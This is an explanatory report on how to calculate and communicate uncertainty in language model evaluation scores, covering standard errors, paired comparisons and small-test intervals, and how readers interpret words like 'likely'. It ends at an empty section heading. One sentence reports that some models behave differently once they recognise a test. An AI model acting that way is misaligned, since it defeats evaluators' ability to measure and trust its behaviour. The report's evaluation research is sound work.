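# Communicating uncertainty in language model evaluation results to non-experts: what risk-communication research predicts and where the comparison fails

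## What is being communicated, and to whom

A language model evaluation tests what the model can do or how safely it behaves. Typically, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores each answer by a fixed rule and publishes the average, so a model with 820 right answers out of 1,000 scores 82%. The same model might have scored 80% or 84% on another thousand questions of the same kind, and different instructions could also have raised or lowered its score. Many of the people who use these scores to buy, regulate or report on AI have no statistical training. Risk-communication researchers have tested for decades how such people read uncertain numbers in weather forecasts, medical advice and climate reports. Those experiments mostly concerned other kinds of number, so evaluators who want to report their scores honestly need to check which findings apply.

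### Evaluations, benchmarks and runs

A benchmark is a published set of evaluation tasks used to compare models. A run is one pass of a model through the tasks. Most language models generate text partly at random, so a second run can produce different answers. Specialists use these terms inconsistently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for a battery of sets. It notes that others call the single set a benchmark. In the simplest format, the model chooses from the listed answers to a multiple-choice question. Open-ended tasks need a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for awarding marks, and the grader is often another language model.

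Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something, such as repair a piece of software or answer graduate-level science questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A score measures only performance. A model that fails because the evaluator phrased the question badly may still have the ability, so evaluators work on elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings that produce the model's best results.

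Safety evaluations measure the potential for harm. Some test how readily a model behaves in an unwanted way, such as deceiving its user. Others attack its safeguards to see whether it will give dangerous instructions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that these tests involve a value judgement that capability tests do not. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, yet one may judge it worse on safety because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Some capability tests also measure potential for harm. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities under the heading of national security. A high score on those tests is worrying, so a reader given only a score of 82% cannot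 tell whether it is good news.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, typically with no range around it. The rate also depends on what the testers chose to ask. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic test requests. Such requests made up only 0.14% of queries in a collection of real chatbot conversations, so Yu and colleagues estimate that the model would comply with such a request in roughly 7 of every 100,000 queries. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, which they may not. Still, a newspaper reader would probably mistake the 4.9% failure rate for the risk in ordinary use, which is much lower.

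### The readers

Governments both produce evaluation results and rely on them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists for April 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced in March that the centre would help the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, to evaluate AI on a shared platform called USAi. Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that more than 25 federal agencies were using the platform by June. European regulators are concerned with enforcement. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined 194,955 benchmark questions as possible evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act and found none that tested the capabilities central to a loss of human control. A company could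 therefore report extensive testing and still leave whole categories of risk unexamined.

Companies that develop models use evaluation results to make release decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The executives and board members responsible for such a decision may not have run the tests themselves. On the buying side, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, along with researchers and technical staff.

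Journalists and the public mostly see scores second-hand, in launch announcements and on leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these formats for leaving interpretation to "those least well positioned to perform it". The researchers interviewed 12 people who build, run or use evaluations. Every policy interviewee said that policy staff need a clear takeaway because they have little time to piece together technical detail. Showing uncertainty conflicts with that need because it takes up space and makes the takeaway less clear.

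### What risk communication has studied

Risk communication grew out of psychological research in the 1970s on how lay people judge hazards such as nuclear power, and why their judgements differed from those of engineers. Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Marilyn Jacobs Quadrel reviewed this research in 1993, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI in use, cites their review. Psychologists have since asked volunteers playing a road maintenance company to decide from a weather forecast whether to salt the roads, and asked people in 24 countries what "very likely" means in a climate report. Other work concerns patients weighing treatments, intelligence analysts briefing ministers, and statistical offices publishing jobs and growth figures that they later revise.

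Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) drew this scattered work together into a framework in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The framework adapts the political scientist Harold Lasswell's 1948 model of communication, and covers who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. The Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI, teaches it to researchers and developers who have to explain uncertainty to outsiders.

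The people who assess an uncertainty and the people who pass it on can have different aims. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons to support its policy, while the analysts wanted a dispassionate assessment. The intelligence assessments behind the dossier contained warnings about their own limits, but the Butler Review later found that the dossier had omitted those warnings or not made them clear enough. An evaluation score can similarly pass from the research team that computes it to the marketing team that announces it and the reporter who shortens it to a headline.

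The rest of the framework is a checklist. "What" covers what is uncertain, why, and by how much. "Form" covers the words, numbers and graphics used, and the medium. "Whom" covers the readers' skill with numbers, their knowledge of the subject and whether they trust the speaker. The effects worth measuring are understanding, emotion, trust and decisions, and a format can improve one without improving the others.

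### Facts, numbers, hypotheses, and the evidence behind them

People can be uncertain about a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis. For a benchmark, the fact might be whether its questions leaked into a model's training data, and the number might be the share of all similar questions that the model would answer correctly. The hypothesis might be that models with high scores on medical exam questions are also useful in hospitals. A launch announcement that reports "82% on medical questions" encourages readers to assume that the questions didn't leak, that the number is accurate and that the score reflects usefulness in a hospital, but the usual margin of error applies only to the number.

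Van der Bles and colleagues also separate direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and can be expressed as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence, and usually appears as a list of caveats or a rating. A medical review they quote estimated that a cancer treatment cut the risk of dying by 6%, with a range from a 17% cut to a 6% rise (direct uncertainty), and rated the evidence as high quality (indirect uncertainty).

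In evaluations, indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind a score, may well be larger than direct uncertainty about the score itself. Reuel and colleagues built an online tool that shows plain-language warnings beside scores, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some models behave differently once they recognise a test, which has already undermined the validity of some evaluation procedures. Adding more questions to a test would narrow the range around a score but would not fix either problem.

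Direct uncertainty can be expressed more precisely than indirect uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways to express it, ordered by how much detail each can give about the size of the uncertainty. The table applies them to the 82% score, using wording invented for this report.

| | Expression | The same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full probability distribution | A curve that gives a probability to every possible value of the model's true accuracy |
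| 2 | Summary of a distribution | "82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79.6% to 84.4%" |
| 3 | Rounded number or bare range | "Between 79% and 85%" |
| 4 | Category with a published definition | "Very likely above 80%", where "very likely" means a probability over 90% |
| 5 | Qualifying words without a definition | "Around 82%", "probably above 80%" |
| 6 | List of possibilities | "The model has either learned the subject or memorised the answers" |
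| 7 | Statement that uncertainty exists | "The true figure may be different" |
| 8 | No mention of uncertainty | "The model scores 82%" |
| 9 | Explicit denial | "There is no doubt that the model is right 82% of the time" |

The second row gives a confidence interval, which is a range from a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, here 95%. The rows are ordered by precision, and that order has little to do with accuracy. An evaluator can report an interval to one decimal place and still leave out all unmeasured errors. In that case, the vaguer seventh wording is more honest.

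A single official statistic can occupy two rows at once. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that employment rose by 228,000 in November 2017, without mentioning uncertainty in the headline. It published 90% confidence intervals on a web page that readers could reach only through a pull-down menu. Evaluation results also fall into different rows. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, which would put their results in the second row, while the typical safety benchmark in the review by Yu and colleagues belongs in the eighth. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately even when evaluators try to. The finding that tests "could not rule out" help with biological weapons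 belongs in the seventh row. It contains no number, but companies added safeguards because of it.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

While a tossed coin is in the air, the uncertainty about how it will land is a matter of chance. Once it has landed and is hidden under someone's hand, the result is settled, and the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. The probability of heads is one half in both cases, so the two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. Barack Obama faced both in 2011, when he decided whether to raid a compound in Pakistan. Osama bin Laden either lived there or did not, and Obama's intelligence officers put the probability that he did anywhere from 30% to 90%. Obama also had to consider whether a raid would succeed, which depended on events that had not happened yet.

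An evaluation score involves both chance and lack of knowledge. Chance affects which questions the evaluator draws and which words the model picks. After the run, the model's accuracy over all questions of that kind is still uncertain, but it is a present fact about the model. In the terms of van der Bles and colleagues, this uncertainty is therefore lack of knowledge, even though chance produced it. More questions and more runs reduce it, but they do not help a buyer learn whether the questions resemble the work in the buyer's own office. Whether the model will answer the next customer's query correctly is still partly a matter of chance, however well anyone has measured its average accuracy.

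Buyers and officials mostly care about what the model will do next, so they may hear a forecast where the evaluator meant a measurement. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes the same confusion in medicine, where a patient's "ten-year risk" of a heart attack is largely a measure of the present state of the heart and arteries. This distinction affects how much the older experiments can predict, because most of them concerned chance and the future, or did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The review found no systematic research on how admitting a lack of knowledge changes decisions.

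The uncertainty in an evaluation result concerns the model's overall score, and the people who ran the test must estimate and explain it. A chatbot's confidence in its own answers is also called uncertainty, but it is a separate subject. When a chatbot says it is 90% sure, the figure applies to that one answer, and researchers can check whether answers labeled this way are right nine times in ten. A model could be perfectly calibrated about its own answers and still have a very uncertain overall score because its evaluator tested it on far too few questions.

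The speaker and the reader also differ from those in the older experiments. A developer that announces its own model's score is also selling the model, whereas a public weather service earns nothing from a sunny forecast. Readers can seldom check a score against a second source. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark in their collection. People also see hundreds of forecasts, each followed by the actual weather, while a procurement officer may read a single evaluation and never learn whether it was right. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) still treats the best way to communicate risk as an open research question, though it reports some consensus for giving a probability together with a judgement of the strength of the knowledge behind it. Findings about how people read a word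 or a range seem most likely to carry over, because the word and the range are the same in both settings. The older experiments are a weaker guide to trust and decisions, which depend more on who is speaking and what is at stake.

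## How the uncertainty in an evaluation score is calculated

Much of the current advice on error bars for language model scores goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which proposed treating an evaluation as an experiment. The statistical formulas were already in textbooks. Miller, of the AI developer Anthropic, added the idea that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unwritten pool of similar questions, and that the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. Later researchers have kept most of the formulas and found that they fail mainly on short tests and on tests with closely related questions.

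### From a score to an interval

An invented model, A, answers 336 of 400 questions correctly and so scores 84%. Let p be the share of the whole pool that A would get right. Each question earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of the result:

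standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the observed 0.84 instead. That gives a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400) = 0.0183, or 1.8 percentage points.

Converting the standard error into a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem. Averages of many independent results roughly follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A's margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 1.83 = 3.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 80.4% to 87.6%. A second invented model, B, gets 324 of the same 400 questions right, so it scores 81%, plus or minus 3.8 points.

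Halving A's margin would take four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. For tests that award partial marks, the measured variance of the marks should replace p(1 − p). Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few in 2024 to print intervals, but Miller found that it used the right-or-wrong formula even for partial marks, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses after the score, so A's result would be written "84% (1.8%)". A reader who mistakes the 1.8% for the 95% margin of error would think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

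### Randomness between questions and within them

Chance affected both which 400 questions were chosen and how A answered them. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the uncertainty from A's answers, so its effect differs between two extreme cases that a single run can't distinguish. In the first, A always gets the same 336 questions right and the same 64 wrong. Every rerun gives exactly 84%, but the margin stays at 3.6 points because another 400 questions could give a different score. In the second, A has an 84% chance of answering each question correctly, and averaging ten runs cuts the margin to 1.1 points.

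Real models fall somewhere in between. If a model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance of the final score is

( variance between questions + variance within questions / K ) / n

Having the model answer each question more than once reduces only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in its answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

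Tests that produce the same score can differ in how much of the noise comes from a model's inconsistency on each question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST compared a test made up of word problems about small tables of data with a test made up of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on each. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Rerunning the logic test would therefore remove more of the noise than rerunning the table test.

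Randomness within questions is a particular problem for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, because a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, supporting software and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so a developer who reports a 2-point improvement from one run may have measured only chance. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another.

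Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely the model varies its choice of words, because doing so changes the model under test. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues support that advice. At temperature 0, where output should in theory be identical every time, scores still varied from run to run, and one coding model's average score (DeepSWE-preview) fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

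Averaging the runs avoids that problem but doesn't show how reliable the model is. With different supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A buyer who can check the output and try again might care about the 52.9% figure, and one who cannot would care more about the 15.5%.

### What counts as the sample

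An interval shows how much a score might have changed if the evaluator had drawn the sample again, so its width depends on what the evaluator counts as the sample. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, so only the model's answers are a sample. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark, so the questions are a sample too.

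The two can give very different margins for A. Suppose that randomness within questions accounts for a quarter of the variance in its score. (That is roughly the proportion for DeepSWE-preview at its normal temperature: its runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, while the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a score of 31.4% on 500 tasks.)

| Margin around A's 84% | One run | Average of ten runs |
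|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (only the answers are a sample) | ±1.8 points | ±0.6 points |
| Generalized accuracy (the questions are a sample too) | ±3.6 points | ±3.2 points |

An evaluator could honestly report "84%, plus or minus 0.6" or "84%, plus or minus 3.2" from the same ten runs. Both are 95% intervals, and a reader who sees only the reported figure can't tell which kind of interval it is.

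NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice between the two measures can change the conclusion of a comparison. The usual formula from the start of this section gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

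A confidence interval that covers only the variation between runs is sometimes appropriate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the candidate only has to know the answers to those questions. But most evaluators want to draw conclusions about a broader ability. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing intervals that cover only the runs. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks could easily affect the score more than the variation between runs does.

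Generalized accuracy also has a weakness, because the larger pool of questions is imaginary. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any questions drawn at random from a defined set. The others used questions that were written by hand, filtered from existing collections or easy to get. The interval describes what would happen if someone drew another 400 questions in the same way, but for most benchmarks it is not very clear what drawing them "in the same way" would mean. Generalized accuracy is still usually the better of the two measures for a buyer, because the buyer's own questions will not be the ones in the benchmark.

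### Related questions

The standard formula is valid only if the questions are independent, and in many tests they are not. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with grouped questions, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, so ordinary intervals would have been about a third of the proper width.

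The same issue arises in mathematics benchmarks that contain many versions of one problem, generated from a template. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from one such benchmark. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and in the second case it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

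A correction from survey research multiplies the standard error by

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74. If A's 400 questions were ten versions each of 40 templates with the same ρ, the correction factor would be 2.8 and A's margin would grow from 3.6 to 9.9 points. The test would be about as informative as 52 unrelated questions.

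Qiu's mathematics results come from one small model, and other kinds of grouping have much less effect. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project form a group, the typical ρ was 0.03 to 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods also need many groups, because they estimate the differences between groups from the test itself. When Qiu used a standard clustered method, resampling whole groups, on 40 tasks from two projects, the intervals contained the right value 53% of the time. Taking ρ from other models' earlier results on the same benchmark brought that rate back to about 95%.

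### Comparing two models

A beats B by 3 points, 84% to 81%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate experiments, their variances add. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.83² + 1.96²) = 2.7 points and the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the interval for A's lead runs from −2.3 to 8.3 points.

But both models answered the same questions, and the evaluator can do better by comparing them question by question:

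| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 300 | 36 |
| A wrong | 24 | 40 |

The models differ on 60 of the 400 questions. Each question's score is A's result minus B's, which is +1 on 36 questions, −1 on 24 and 0 on the other 340. The average is 12/400, or 3 points, as before. The average squared score is 60/400 = 0.15, and subtracting 0.03² gives a variance of 0.1491. The standard error is √(0.1491/400), or 1.9 points, so the margin is 3.8 points and the paired interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8.

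Pairing narrows the interval because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. It requires no further testing, but the evaluator must have both models' results for each question, not just two published totals. If the models' results had differed on only 12 questions, all in A's favour, the totals would still be 84% and 81%, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 4.7 points and A would be clearly ahead. For readers who have only totals, Wang gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models: on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is close to the standard error of one model's score. The rule works well for A and B, whose paired standard error of 1.9 points falls between their individual standard errors.

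With the actual 60 disagreements, the interval includes zero, so the test does not establish which model is better. It does not show that they are equal either, since a lead of 6 points would also fit the data. Miller's formula for the number of questions a comparison needs gives about 1,300 for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points between models that disagree this often. With 400 questions, the chance is about one in three.

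Running each question more times can partly make up for a shortage of questions. Once pairing has cancelled much of the shared difficulty, the remaining uncertainty is often mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging over runs reduces. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and two models that each get about half of them right. If the models are treated separately, their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may be different on safety tests.

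Counting wins across benchmarks is a poor substitute for these calculations. Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and Dreadnought wins by about 3 points on both a programming test and a multilingual one. The paired interval excludes zero only on the mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests.

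### Small tests and zero failures

The bell curve approximation works well for hundreds of questions but poorly for twenty. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the standard formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero.

These are examples of a more general problem with confidence intervals for short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. This matters because newer tests of advanced abilities are often short, as expert questions are expensive to write.

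Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard formula with either a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For 19 right answers out of 20, Wilson's interval runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For A's 336 out of 400, it runs from 80.1% to 87.3%, almost the same as the standard interval, so evaluators can use Wilson's formula for both small and large tests.

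Another common method, the bootstrap, uses a computer to redraw the observed results thousands of times and measure how much the average varies. It also did poorly in these simulations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found this too for tests with fewer than 100 items, and complained that most earlier advice assumed large benchmarks. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, automatically chooses a suitable method and gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

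Safety tests often find no harmful answers at all, and the standard formula is misleading in that case. Suppose that an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and none succeeds. The formula gives a harmful-answer rate of 0%, plus or minus 0, which would mean that the model never gives a harmful answer. The evaluator should instead ask how high the true rate could be before this result would be surprising. If the rate is p, the probability of 300 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

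An upper bound of 1% is a much weaker claim than "no harmful answers" suggests. If the model gave a harmful answer once in every 200 attempts on average, more than a fifth of 300-attempt tests would still find none. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer.

The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 different requests made ten times each, and the model always treated a repeated request the same way, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations and the bound would be 9.5%.

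### How often evaluators publish intervals

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Almost all of these papers predate Miller's advice, so the figure can't show whether that advice has had any effect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Research on bias in hiring software looks slightly better, but *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* still found that 75% of reported results came with no estimate of variability.

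Developers' own reports are harder to count, but *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, said in March 2025 that the documents they publish with new models still generally lacked intervals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard by outside researchers for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires at least a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. It gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs.

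Developers may calculate intervals without publishing them. The newsletter post quotes Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, as saying that the company measures error bars internally. He attributed their absence from its publications to "bad historical convention and laziness" and to the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that the sample size can be ambiguous. In his example of a science test with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers to each question, all from one trained model, the sample size could be 1,500, 150, three or one, depending on what the evaluator wants to generalise about.

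## How readers understand words such as "likely" and "unlikely"

In the invented comparison of models A and B, A led by 3 points, and the 95% interval for its lead ran from −0.8 to 6.8. An evaluator writing for non-specialists might summarize this as "A is probably better than B". If the evaluator starts by treating every possible lead as equally plausible, the results give about a 94% chance that A is better, but many readers would take "probably" to mean something nearer 70%. Most of what researchers know about how people read verbal probability phrases like "probably" comes from intelligence and climate reports.

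### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

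Kent drew up a table that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. He wanted writers to use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent eventually gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate.

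Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, suggests that the board's phrase, "serious possibility", was an unusually bad choice. Wark collected numerical readings from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. For "likely", the analysts' most common answer was 70%, and 83% of them came within 10 points of it. They agreed about as closely on "unlikely", for which the most common answer was 20%. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts came within 10 points of the most common answer, and most readings were spread between 25% and 95%. There was also no consensus on "suggests" and "indicates that", which are common in research reports. Policy officials, for whom the analysts wrote such phrases, generally gave lower numbers than the analysts did. Their most common reading of "highly likely" was 80%, compared with 90% among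 analysts.

Even for a single reader, a word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, which asking for one number hides. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured that range with spinners on which the size of an area represented a probability. Participants saw two spinners and judged how much better a term described one than the other. From many such judgements, the researchers calculated a membership function for each person and term, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the term does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). One person's function for "likely" might rise from 0 at 50% to 1 at 75%, while another's might stay at 0 until 65%. The differences between people were large but stable, so careless answering alone could not explain them. Context can still change how a person reads a term, as van der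 Bles and colleagues note, and some studies have found individuals' readings to be less consistent than this one did.

### What readers did with defined terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its terms much as Kent wanted to. Its likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%), and "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood the terms as defined. The researchers showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on a 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC intended.

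One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's list of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table compares the median best estimates.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Groups with no numbers in the sentence | Groups with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
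| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence had no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Readers also disagreed a lot, which the medians do not show. When the sentence had no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when it included them.

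Readers who misjudged the terms mostly placed them too close to 50%. Part of this error is unavoidable, because "very likely" covers only the top tenth of the scale and a reader who misses that range can only guess too low. The wording of the test probably exaggerated how badly readers understand the negative terms. The researchers rewrote some of the original sentences to get enough with "unlikely", and half of the sentences with negative terms were double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

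Readers well beyond Illinois have nevertheless shown the same shift towards 50%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers in all 25 samples interpreted the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants put "very likely" at around 70%. Translation can add to the problem. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

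One response is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that organisations' word lists vary greatly and that few have been tested. They built lists from the numbers that people attach to the words in everyday use. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched the definitions in a list built from American answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's list. But readers treat "very likely" as a fairly broad term, so a definition that suits them leaves the writer without a word for 97%. This matters most for rare and severe events, where the difference between 3% and 0.1% can change what people should do.

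### A range beside the word, or a table at the back

Putting the definitions in a separate table is easy and keeps the text readable, but it has helped readers only a little. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, whose official scale defines "likely" as 55–80%. The researchers measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 percentage points (5–15%) out of a total span of 19 (1–20%), an overlap of 53%.

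With no definitions, the average overlap was 32%. A link to the table raised it to 39%, and printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. Only 47% of the people who had the link clicked on it. Even among those who did, the overlap was 44%, perhaps because they typically opened the table for only two of the eight sentences. A definition that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase did no better overall than the link. Wintle and colleagues also cite an experiment in which readers' interpretations were less biased towards the middle when the range was written as "66–100%" than when it was written as "> 66%".

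Readers who are given a numeric range may not need the word as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this by showing 1,202 people a forecast about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive. Some participants read that survival was "likely", some read "likely" with "60% - 90%" beside it, and some read only the numbers. Both versions with numbers communicated the probability better than the word alone, and adding the word to the numbers brought no further improvement.

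The task in these experiments was easy, because readers asked what the author meant by "likely (55–80%)" could see the answer on the screen. Even so, 18% of the best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' bracket group fell outside the range. The results show that printing a range helps more people understand the intended number, but not that it helps them make better decisions. The advice is still easy for an evaluator to follow when a number exists, since writing "A is very likely (about 94%) better than B" adds only two words.

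### The same probability, pointing to opposite actions

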